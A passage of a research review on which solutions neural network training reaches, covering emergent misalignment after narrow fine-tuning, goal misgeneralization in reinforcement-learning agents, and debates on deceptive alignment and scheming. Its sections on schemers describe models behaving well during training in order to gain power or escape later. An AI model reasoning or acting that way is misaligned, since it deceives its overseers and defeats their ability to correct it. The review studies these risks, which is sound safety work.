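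The two accounts differ on which narrow faults should be hard to learn. If the difficulty comes from the condition, any narrow fault should be hard to learn. If it comes from pretraining, a narrow fault that is common in human writing, such as an otherwise decent person's overconfidence about home remedies, should be easier to learn on its own. Soligo and colleagues' comparison doesn't distinguish between the accounts, because both predict that a model trained on bad medical advice will learn the broad solution more easily than the narrow one.

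*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) offers some support for the idea that the narrow behaviour is the broad one plus a condition. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model process identical answers, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded which directions in its activations changed. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones left it at 27.5%. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, so it did not become narrowly misaligned instead. Nadaf warns that the measures of narrow and broad behaviour share a scoring scale, so the loss of the narrow behaviour is not fully independent of the loss of the broad one.

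The same study looked for a flat direction in the loss along which the disposition could change freely, and found none. The curvature along a related set of weight directions, taken from already misaligned models, was about seven times that along random directions. This doesn't contradict Soligo and colleagues, who varied the weights at right angles to the solution. The loss in the two-feature model is also steep along the broad solution and flat at right angles to it. However, Nadaf measured the curvature of a different loss, so the comparison is loose.

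The timing of broad misalignment is harder to interpret. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task, on average, at the last checkpoint before broad misalignment became detectable. This could mean that training passes through a narrow solution first, but it could also happen if the change is broad from the start and harmful answers appear only when a score crosses a threshold. Suppose the score for a harmful answer starts at −1 on medical questions and −4 on others, and the model gives a harmful answer when the score is positive. If training adds 0.9 to the other scores for every 1 it adds to the medical score, bad medical advice appears once the medical score has risen by 1, but general harm appears only once it has risen by about 4.4. Between those two points, the model would look narrowly misaligned even though the change was broad.

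Betley's team measured broad misalignment using log-probabilities, which register changes too small to alter an answer. In a Qwen coding model, the effects of training on secure and insecure code diverged on these measures only after about 40 steps, later than on the coding task, so insensitive measurement probably doesn't explain all of the delay.

### A penalty on the training data

Kaczér and colleagues also fine-tuned with a KL penalty, but applied it to the training prompts themselves. They minimized

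L = cross-entropy + 0.1 × KL divergence from the original model.

This is more practical for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, because it needs no extra data. It also penalizes the behaviour the training examples teach. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each percentage comes from one run.

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, penalty | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, penalty |
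|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

General misalignment fell by about 90% in every case, while misalignment on the trained subject fell by 31% to 62%. This looks like a shift towards the narrow solution, but it could also happen if the penalty only weakened a broad change, with general questions dropping back below their threshold while many medical ones stayed above it. Measuring log-probabilities on general questions would help tell a weak broad solution from a narrow one.

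The penalty can also prevent harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on algebra in which the symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the swapped versions, while the penalized model stayed at 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language the original model handled badly, the penalty did no harm. So the problem may be limited to tasks that contradict what the model already does.

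### Varying the learning-rate schedule

If narrow or milder solutions were close by, a different path through training might lead to one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, June 2026) tested this by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others moved it up and down in cycles.

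A run might be better aligned only because it learned less. To rule this out, the team looked for pairs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a higher alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in score. This difference was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on the 24 standard test prompts (the usual eight questions in three formats). It was only about 4 points on 200 everyday questions and about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful topics, which suggests that the difference on the small test was mostly noise.

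No schedule was clearly better at equal loss. On the 320 questions, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84, so the runs that learned the financial advice best were the most misaligned.

This fits the idea that the broad solution is strongly preferred, but the test was mild. All the runs used the same model and data, and a schedule changes step sizes without changing which solution is efficient. Zhang and colleagues say the runs may have shared one minimum or reached different minima that were all broadly misaligned. They didn't measure sharpness or test whether barriers separated the runs.

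### Predicting which questions turn harmful

A broadly misaligned model misbehaves more on some questions than on others. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict these differences from the model's activations before the harmful fine-tuning. They measured the activations' squared size along 150 random directions for each test prompt, then fitted a linear model from these measurements to the harmlessness scores after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fitting, the predictions explained about 20% to 50% of the variance in the scores.

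This is weaker than a forecast because the linear model learned from scores that existed only after fine-tuning. It can predict scores for new questions, but not the effect of fine-tuning on a new dataset. The activations also reveal the subject of a prompt, and some subjects offer more scope for harm.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, came closer to forecasting which prompts would draw harmful answers after fine-tuning. They averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts and measured the angle between this average and the activations for each of 822 test prompts. The larger the angle, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

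One would expect this from the two-feature model, because its broad solution points along the training examples, so the effect on a new question depends on how far that question points in the same direction. The correlation is somewhat inflated, though, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer for each model. In the three advice datasets, prompts near the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. They found no such pattern for insecure code.

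Their results also show that different datasets can lead to different kinds of broad misalignment, so there may not be a single broad solution. They extracted the direction in activation space that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones in several fine-tuned models. In an Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. An efficiency comparison for medical advice may therefore not carry over to code.

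### How robust the effect is

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (July 2026) questioned how much of the reported behaviour reflects a lasting change in the model. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then the risky advice again.

The first stage reproduced emergent misalignment. The second stage appeared to reverse it after only 40 safe examples, and the model stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. The team also did not find the abrupt rotation in the adapter weights that earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. Sudden changes did occur, but they did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

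The paper covers one model and mostly one dataset, and its strongest evidence is about how to fix emergent misalignment. It acknowledges that it doesn't show emergent misalignment is an illusion. Its results are a reason to repeat the penalty-removal test with answers matched for length and style, since these can affect how quickly a model's disposition appears to change.

Other evidence suggests that the effect is real but poorly described by a single rate. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 prompts outside their training subjects. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the financial advice model and 27.3% for the sports model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with the same rate on the standard eight questions can misbehave in different ways.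 The paper counts a change as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused it, it appears outside the training subject and it isn't merely a loss of ability.

Fine-tuning of any kind can weaken earlier safety training, so some broad misalignment may not come from learning to be harmful. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even the highest-voted answers from a chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the most down-voted ones. In the small Qwen model that Kaczér and colleagues studied, fine-tuning on secure code led to misaligned answers 1.3% of the time, a third of the rate for insecure code. An analyst has to subtract this effect before treating the remaining misalignment as a choice between narrow and broad solutions.

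### Whether anyone has predicted a new case

Soligo and colleagues give good evidence that, for bad medical advice, the broad solution needs a smaller weight norm and that training returns to it. But their method requires both solutions, so applying it to a new dataset would mean fine-tuning the model with and without the penalty, and the run without it would already show whether misalignment is broad. None of the studies above calculated the weight norm each solution would need on an untried dataset, predicted from this whether misalignment would be broad, and then trained the model to check.

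The closest result to an advance prediction uses the original model's activations instead of the endpoint. Li and colleagues noticed that the advice datasets lay closer to open-ended questions than insecure code did, and suspected that the data's format mattered. They rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content, and trained new models. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. This confirmed a qualitative prediction about new training runs, though the distances didn't predict the size of the effect.

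Nadaf tried a forecast that takes less compute, calculating how much the first gradient step of fine-tuning would favour misaligned answers on each test question. The results correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes that training produced up to 375 steps later, so they indicated which questions' answers would change most. They did not identify the dangerous dataset, because a step on ordinary, harmless chat favoured misaligned answers slightly more than a step on insecure code did.

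## Predicting the goals of reinforcement-learning agents

An agent that acts over many steps can learn one of several goals, just as a classifier can learn one of several features. A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to earn more reward. If two goals earn full reward in every training situation, the reward cannot determine which one the agent learns.

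Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that earned full reward in training but differs from the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from a loss of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. They consider goal misgeneralization more dangerous because a competent agent can use its skills to reach states that nobody wanted.

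### The coin at the end of the level

Their main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. The team trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The goals "get the coin" and "move right" therefore both fit the training perfectly.

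When the team moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Training other agents with the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so they had not learned to ignore it completely.

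In these levels, the agent could have learned either to move right or to go to the end wall. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

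### Why the margin theorems do not apply

The max-margin theorems assume a fixed set of examples with correct labels. A reward carries less information than a label because it only measures how well the agent's own actions turned out. Suppose an agent always runs right and jumps over a coin in the middle of a level. The missing reward doesn't show that the coin was the goal, so the agent has to touch some coins by chance before training can strengthen coin-seeking. A classifier would learn the right answer from the label of a single conflict example.

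The agent's behaviour also determines its training data. As it gets better at running right, it sees more of the right-hand side of each level, so the mix of situations changes with every update. There is therefore no fixed set of worst-placed examples from which to calculate a solution in advance.

Reinforcement learning often includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. Unlike cross-entropy loss, this bonus can give each score a finite best value, so the scores also don't necessarily grow without limit. Predictions about goals therefore have to come from experiments, or from simpler models fitted to experimental results.

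### Coloured shapes in mazes

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for regularities across many training histories. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned a reward of 1, and every other step carried a penalty of 0.1. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, for a total of 108. Further training histories, many with a decoy object in the maze, brought the total to 298 agents.

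They then placed each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 24 test objects included one colour and two shapes that had never been goals. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs. Training had not covered most of these choices, so the agents could have behaved erratically.

Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one object over the other. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

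Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Langosco and colleagues had found colour to be stronger in a different maze. Their agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. An analyst therefore can't assume that shape will matter more than colour in a new task.

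Agents kept their early goals after training on new ones. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the preference for that feature and added little preference for the new one. For instance, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent that had started with red crosses. This resembles gradient starvation, in which a network that already succeeds by using one feature gets a weaker training signal for learning another.

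### Simulating how preferences form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape.
2. Calculate the object's value as v = φ·Sw. Here w contains the ten numbers that training changes, and S is a fixed table of how strongly the network responds to each feature and how much it confuses features with one another.
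3. Turn the values into choices. The probability of reaching object a rather than object b or neither is e^(vₐ) / (e^(vₐ) + e^(v_b) + 1).
4. Simulate each training stage by taking 100 steps of gradient ascent on p + τh(p), where p is the probability of reaching the goal, h(p) is the entropy of that probability and τ is the strength of the entropy bonus. The second stage starts with the w from the end of the first.
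5. Adjust S, τ and the starting value of w until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible.

The last step fits 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents. On the agents used in the fitting, the model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of comparisons, or 79.0% after removing the cases in which the agent reached neither object. The KL divergence between predicted and observed choices was only slightly higher on agents left out of the fitting (0.153, compared with 0.151). Random guessing gives 0.368, and the best possible model that adds up a separate value for each feature would score 0.125.

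In a stricter test, Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained on one goal, then predicted the choices of agents trained on two. The divergence was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version that used only the latest goal. Including the order of the goals improved predictions surprisingly little. A version that treated both goals as if learned together reached 87.1% accuracy on the full data, although order did matter for some pairs of goals with a shared feature.

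### Training as projection

Without a decoy, the gradient in the simulation is

(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · s, where s = Sᵀφ.

It always points along s and becomes zero when the goal's value v reaches 1/τ. If training runs to that point, the new numbers are

w + ((1/τ − v) / ‖s‖²) · s.

The new w is the closest point to the old w at which the goal has the value 1/τ. The points with that value form a flat surface called a hyperplane, so each stage of training projects w onto a new one. Gradient descent does something similar in linear regression, where it ends at the weights that fit the data and are closest to where it started.

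Suppose there are only two features, "cross" with strength 3 and "red" with strength 1, and the network does not confuse them. For a red cross, s is (3, 1). If τ is 1 and w starts at zero, training moves w to (0.3, 0.1), the same weights as the Euclidean solution of the earlier two-feature example. The cross contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to the object's value and the red colour contributes 0.1, so the agent would choose a blue cross over a red ring.

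Now add a second goal, a red blob whose shape the network cannot recognize. For this goal, s is (0, 1).

| Training history | Final w | Value of "cross" | Value of "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Red blob, then red cross | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red blob | (0.3, 1) | 0.9 | 1 |

In the second row, the agent already gives red objects a value of 1 when it first meets a red cross, so it learns nothing about crosses. In the third row, the agent keeps its preference for crosses because the second stage never penalizes that preference.

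This calculation measures distances between settings of the ten numbers, not between settings of the network's weights, so it doesn't show that the network itself moves to its nearest solution. The squared feature strengths in the fitted model were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. They measure how readily one kind of network adopts parts of a goal in one kind of maze. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so it is not clear how much preferences vary between runs with the same history.

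### Searching for levels where the goals differ

Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels was enough, but rarer conflict examples may have too little effect on the average reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analysed this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can do as well as possible on the substitute goal and still do badly on the intended one.

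Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and only 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the substitute goal everywhere then loses at most 0.01 in average reward. If training only gets within 0.01 of the best possible average, it could produce such an agent. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

In minimax-regret training, an adversary (a second part of the training program) chooses levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on them. Regret is the best achievable reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets. If the agent ignores the intended goal, the adversary can concentrate on the levels where this lowers the agent's reward, so high reward on the easy levels no longer hides the loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum,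 its average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

In their experiments, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training on random levels produced agents that went to the corner instead of the cheese, unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. In another task, where the cheese was usually on a dish, moving it off the dish in 1% of levels was enough to teach agents to go to the cheese. The 2% threshold in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every task.

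All the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of levels. The strongest method, which edited levels and was given the best possible reward for each, succeeded at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Without this information, a method has to estimate the best reward from past attempts. The level-editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training on a harder task with keys and chests.

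The method also needs a correct reward in the distinguishing levels and a way to reach them. If none of these levels are available for training, regret cannot separate the two goals, and implicit bias again determines which one the agent learns.

### Deception and description length

A sufficiently capable model could create this problem by its own reasoning. Suppose it pursues a long-term goal, understands that it is in training, and expects training to change it if it behaves badly. It would then behave well until training ended. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger argues that training will produce such models by default. During training, these models would behave the same as a model with the intended goal, so the argument depends on implicit bias.

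One version assumes that training finds the simplest model that fits the data, meaning the one whose algorithm takes the least code to write down. Hubinger divides a model into knowledge of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. Any capable model needs roughly the same knowledge and planning, so the difference in code length comes from the goal. A model with the intended goal has to store a full description of it, or at least a precise way of locating it in the model's knowledge. A deceptive model can store any long-term goal that has a short description and infer what its trainers want as it runs. Its advantage in simplicity therefore grows with the complexity of the intended goal.

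If each extra bit of code halves a model's probability, a 10-bit difference between two models gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shorter one, and a 10,000-bit difference gives odds of about 10^3,010 to 1. Hubinger gives both sizes as examples and says the real difference is unclear. The deceptive model has to do extra reasoning for each answer, so a bias towards fast computation would make it less likely. Hubinger doubts that this bias is strong, because networks only just large enough to fit their data tend to generalize badly.

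The argument relies on description length, but Hubinger does not measure the description length of any goal. Marty and colleagues tested a description-length theory of shortcut learning, but only for classifiers. Without a measurement, it is hard to check the assumption that a goal is a separate item with its own description length. The CoinRun agent is weak evidence against this assumption, because its critic and policy had learned different goals.

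Hubinger's other version assumes that the order of learning matters. In it, a model first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal, then comes to understand the training process. Turning a substitute into a long-term goal would be one simple change that would immediately raise the reward almost to its maximum, while correcting the substitute would take many steps, each with a smaller benefit. The argument depends on the length of each route and how much the reward rises along it. One could estimate both from gradients at successive checkpoints, but the talk doesn't.

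### Counting the goals that fit

Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. His counting argument is that many different long-term goals could lead a model to scheme, whereas a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. Other things equal, training should therefore be more likely to produce a schemer.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies that, by the same reasoning, neural networks could not generalize. Its example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible answers. A function picked at random from all those that fit the 992 examples would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new sum right, but trained networks do generalize.

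They argue that the mistake is to give every possibility the same probability. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle about the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one randomly picks the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre, or its midpoint.

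The two-feature model has the same problem. Rescaling the shortcut from size 3 to size 1 doesn't change which functions the model can compute, but among random weights that fit the training data, the share that gets the conflict example right rises from about 20% to 50%.

Commenters on Belrose and Pope's post replied that one should count weight settings instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so this count correctly predicts that networks often generalize. The same reasoning makes the counting and simplicity arguments nearly equivalent. If a goal takes 20 bits of a 100-bit program, the other 80 bits can be anything, so 2^80 programs have that goal. About a thousandth as many programs have a goal that takes 30 bits.

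This answer fixes the method but does not settle the conclusion. Counting weight settings means measuring the volume of weights that produce each goal. Researchers have estimated local volumes for image classifiers and a small language model, but none of the works discussed here estimates the volume for a goal.

In the same discussion, one commenter noted that many bizarre policies fit the CoinRun levels with a few moved coins, yet agents learned the intended goal. Another pointed out that CoinRun agents cannot scheme. In a model that can, almost any long-term goal would produce the right behaviour in every training level, so extra levels would not rule those goals out. The CoinRun result is therefore good evidence about ordinary substitute goals but weak evidence about deceptive ones.

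Belrose and Pope also dispute that a model stores a goal separately from its behaviour, and instead see a goal as a compact description of what a system does. The maze experiments are compatible with this view, since one score per object described most choices, but a stored goal could produce the same pattern. Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising without deliberate training at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objections don't justify such a low figure, because refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence that scheming is unlikely. Their positive case is only a sketch. It includes the claim that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to respond sharply to subtle signs that it could escape.

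In the discussion of the 2026 post, its author accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, but said they provide less the further they are from how training works. One critic replied that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space of goals unless someone built specific information into that space. The author answered that very few possible DNA sequences produce animals with legs, but natural selection produces legs quite easily. Training data also supply specific information, and neither side has measured how much of it ends up in a model's goals.

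CoinRun would be a practical place to start. An agent trained with the coin in random places and one trained with it always at the end should both earn high reward on levels with the coin at the end. If both agents started from the same weights, one could compare how far each agent's weights moved and estimate the volume around each solution on those levels. One could also continue training the coin-seeking agent on those levels to see whether it drifted towards simply running right. The same comparison for deceptive goals would first require a model known to have one.

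## Changing which solution training reaches

Changing the training data is usually the first thing to try, because a single conflict example can break a tie between rival features that a million ordinary examples leave in place. The next option is changing the optimizer, which requires no new data but has a less predictable effect on rival features. When fine-tuning language models, it is also possible to change the prompts or the model's internal activations.

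### Adding conflict examples

A few conflict examples can change which solution training reaches. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and replacing 2% of the shipping examples sharply changed which motive the language models followed.

Image classifiers that can memorize exceptions are harder to steer toward a different solution. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determined the label, while the digit agreed with the label in either 99% or 95% of the images. The table gives accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of digit and photograph the network classified least accurately.

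| Conflict examples in training | Optimizer | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the last layer on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Stochastic gradient descent | 0.0% | 60.4% |
| 5% | Stochastic gradient descent | 0.8% | 71.0% |
| 1% | Adam | 0.2% | 71.4% |
| 5% | Adam | 14.2% | 84.7% |

With gradient descent, using five times as many conflict examples barely changed the network's answers. The last column shows that its features carried more information about the photograph, but the output layer still relied on the digit. Memorization probably explains much of this, since training ran for up to 500 epochs and the network could fit the conflict examples one by one.

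The effect also depends on whether the added examples reverse the shortcut or remove it. In the two-feature problem with memorizable noise, one reversed example with a private noise feature of size 3 moves the conflict score from −0.8 to −0.29. One example without the shortcut moves it only to −0.64. The model needs three reversed examples, or nine without the shortcut, to get new conflict examples right. A model trained on examples without the shortcut can do well when the shortcut is absent and still follow it when it points the wrong way.

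Copying the same few examples, or giving them more weight, adds no new constraint to the margin problem. It can change what a network learns during training, but new and varied examples are safer. Collecting them requires knowing the shortcut, or at least having a source of data in which it fails. A correction may also stay local, as in the shipping models, whose answers about the charter in chat hardly changed.

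If no more conflict examples are available, an analyst can try the margin-control losses, weight decay and last-layer retraining described in earlier sections, or change the optimizer.

### One feature at a time or all at once

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares the order in which optimizers learn features. Its theory starts with two-layer linear networks, squared loss and very small starting weights. The relation between inputs and outputs splits into separate patterns, each with a strength s. Gradient descent learns the patterns one by one, strongest first, and each takes time proportional to 1/s. Spectral descent, the idealized version of Muon, learns all the patterns at the same rate, and each takes time proportional to √s, so the weakest finish first.

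Suppose two patterns have strengths of 3 and 1, and the network starts with both at 0.001. When gradient descent has learned 90% of the stronger pattern, it has learned only 3% of the weaker one. Under spectral descent, both reach a strength of 1 at the same time, so the weaker pattern is fully learned when the stronger one is a third learned.

To see whether real networks behave this way, the team added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so the position and the digit's shape each predicted the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network for ten epochs and evaluated it on four test sets.

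| Test set | Digit | Pixel | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Present | Matches the digit | Both agree |
| Digit only | Present | Absent | Digit |
| Misaligned, scored by digit | Present | Belongs to another digit | Digit |
| Misaligned, scored by pixel | Present | Belongs to another digit | Pixel |

The last two sets contain the same images, so a network cannot score well on both. At the end of training, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent followed the digit more often than the pixel, and the one trained with Muon did the opposite. The preference for the digit remained after 100 epochs. Simple classifiers fitted to the last hidden layer could recover either feature from both networks throughout training, so both networks had learned both features, and the optimizers had changed the balance between them.

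Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the stronger feature and gradient descent tended to learn it first. Muon did better once the pixel was bright enough that gradient descent learned the shortcut first. Adam could also do worse than gradient descent.

The margin calculation gives a similar result. For features of sizes 3 and 1, the larger one supplies 90% of the score under gradient descent and 75% under spectral descent. Spectral descent therefore reduces reliance on a shortcut if the shortcut is the larger feature, but raises it from 10% to 25% if the shortcut is the smaller one. An analyst who doesn't know which feature is larger can't use this theory to choose an optimizer.

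Dragutinović and colleagues also trained on data in which 5% or 10% of the images lacked the pixel. All three optimizers then reached almost perfect accuracy on the digit-only images, but they still differed on misaligned ones, and the differences depended on brightness in the same way as before. One would expect this, since the added examples remove the shortcut without reversing it.

The brightness comparison uses the checkpoint from each network that performs best on digit-only or misaligned images. Someone without such images could not pick that checkpoint, so the advantage in practice may be smaller.

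### Learning a shared rule

Optimizers can also differ in which solution they reach when a network could either learn a general rule or memorize individual cases. In the same paper's routing task, a linear network receives one of four numbers from one of seven input sources and has to return the matching vector through one of seven outputs. Each source has its own code for the numbers and its own input layer. Each output has its own final layer, and all signals pass through a shared middle layer with 64 units.

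Training covers only two outputs for each source, or 14 of the 49 possible pairs. The network could translate every source into a common code, which would work for all 49 pairs, or it could learn each of the 14 trained pairs separately.

The network learned the training pairs equally well with stochastic gradient descent and spectral descent. It also gave the right answers on the 35 pairs it had never seen when trained with stochastic gradient descent, but did poorly on them when trained with spectral descent. The gradient-descent solution used about four independent directions in the middle layer, as many as the task needs, while the spectral solution used many more.

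A shared code receives gradients from every route that uses it. Under gradient descent these gradients add up, so the shared code grows faster than any separate route. Spectral descent removes this advantage by giving every direction in the update the same strength.

A small transformer showed a similar difference when trained to continue sequences that move around a cycle of eight numbers in fixed steps, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. The model trained with gradient descent still learned to continue sequences with a step of −2, nearly as well as those with a step of 2. Models trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW did not.

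In this last experiment, gradient descent lost its advantage after any one of three changes: switching from squared loss to cross-entropy, adding layer normalization, or adding the feedforward layers of an ordinary transformer. All three are standard in language models, so the experiment is weak evidence for training a language model with plain gradient descent. Changing the order of the training data did not help Muon. Activating the weights gradually helped AdamW, but the outcome varied greatly with the learning rate.

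### When Adam does better

Vasudeva and colleagues view Adam more favourably. In their main example, one class forms a single cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters, at the upper right and lower right. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends. They prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps learns the vertical line, while sign descent, which is Adam without its running averages, learns a bent boundary that uses both coordinates.

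The proof assumes unlimited data, a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, and a loss that decreases linearly with the score. In experiments with cross-entropy loss and limited data, Adam still learned the more bent boundary, although this raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Training on small batches made Adam's boundary straighter.

The margin theorems could not have predicted this difference, because in a fully separable version of the problem both boundaries satisfy the KKT conditions for both the Euclidean norm and the max norm. Explaining the difference therefore requires following the path of training.

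Adam had a larger advantage over stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when the team added a coloured patch to handwritten digits as a shortcut and swapped the colours in the test set. A two-layer network scored 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD. The results on four standard benchmarks were less consistent.

| Task | Worst group, gradient descent | Worst group, Adam | Average, gradient descent | Average, Adam |
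|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0% | 73.4% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| CelebA | 67.6% | 68.2% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| MultiNLI | 54.4% | 67.2% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| CivilComments | 43.7% | 69.6% | 73.0% | 83.7% |

The gains on the two image tasks are smaller than the variation between runs. The gains on text are large, but average accuracy on CivilComments also rose by almost 11 points, so gradient descent may have trained that model badly. MultiNLI is better evidence, because accuracy on the worst group rose by 13 points and average accuracy by less than 2. On the image tasks, the team tried several learning rates and weight decays for Adam but used settings from earlier work for gradient descent.

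These results are compatible with those of Dragutinović and colleagues. A coloured patch is an easy feature that gradient descent learns first, while a faint pixel is a weak feature that it learns late. Adam and Muon both give weaker features more influence, which helps only if the analyst wants the weaker feature.

### Designing an optimizer for a kind of solution

Pascanu and colleagues argue for choosing optimizers by the solutions they reach, and give an example that deliberately sacrifices speed. Their optimizer multiplies each weight's step by a power of the weight's size, |θ|^β. Small weights hardly move unless the loss cannot fall in another way, so training tends to leave many of them near zero. An earlier method, Power-propagation, produced the same effect by rewriting each weight as a power of another number, and its networks lost little accuracy when many of their weights were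 removed.

Sparsity is not always desirable, because an optimizer designed to use few features will drop the stable feature if the shortcut is easier to strengthen. In the two-feature example with β = 1 and both weights starting at 0.01, the shortcut supplies 98.5% of the score when the training score reaches 3, compared with 90% under ordinary gradient descent from the same start.

Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge that changing the architecture could often have the same effect as changing the optimizer. Their best practical argument for changing the optimizer is that someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model usually can't redesign it but can choose how to update it.

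*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* describes a more forceful approach, which stops a network from reusing features that an earlier network relied on:

1. Train a network and find the three strongest input directions in each weight matrix.
2. Reset the weights and train again, removing any part of the weights or updates that lies along those directions.
3. Add the new network's strongest directions to the list and repeat.

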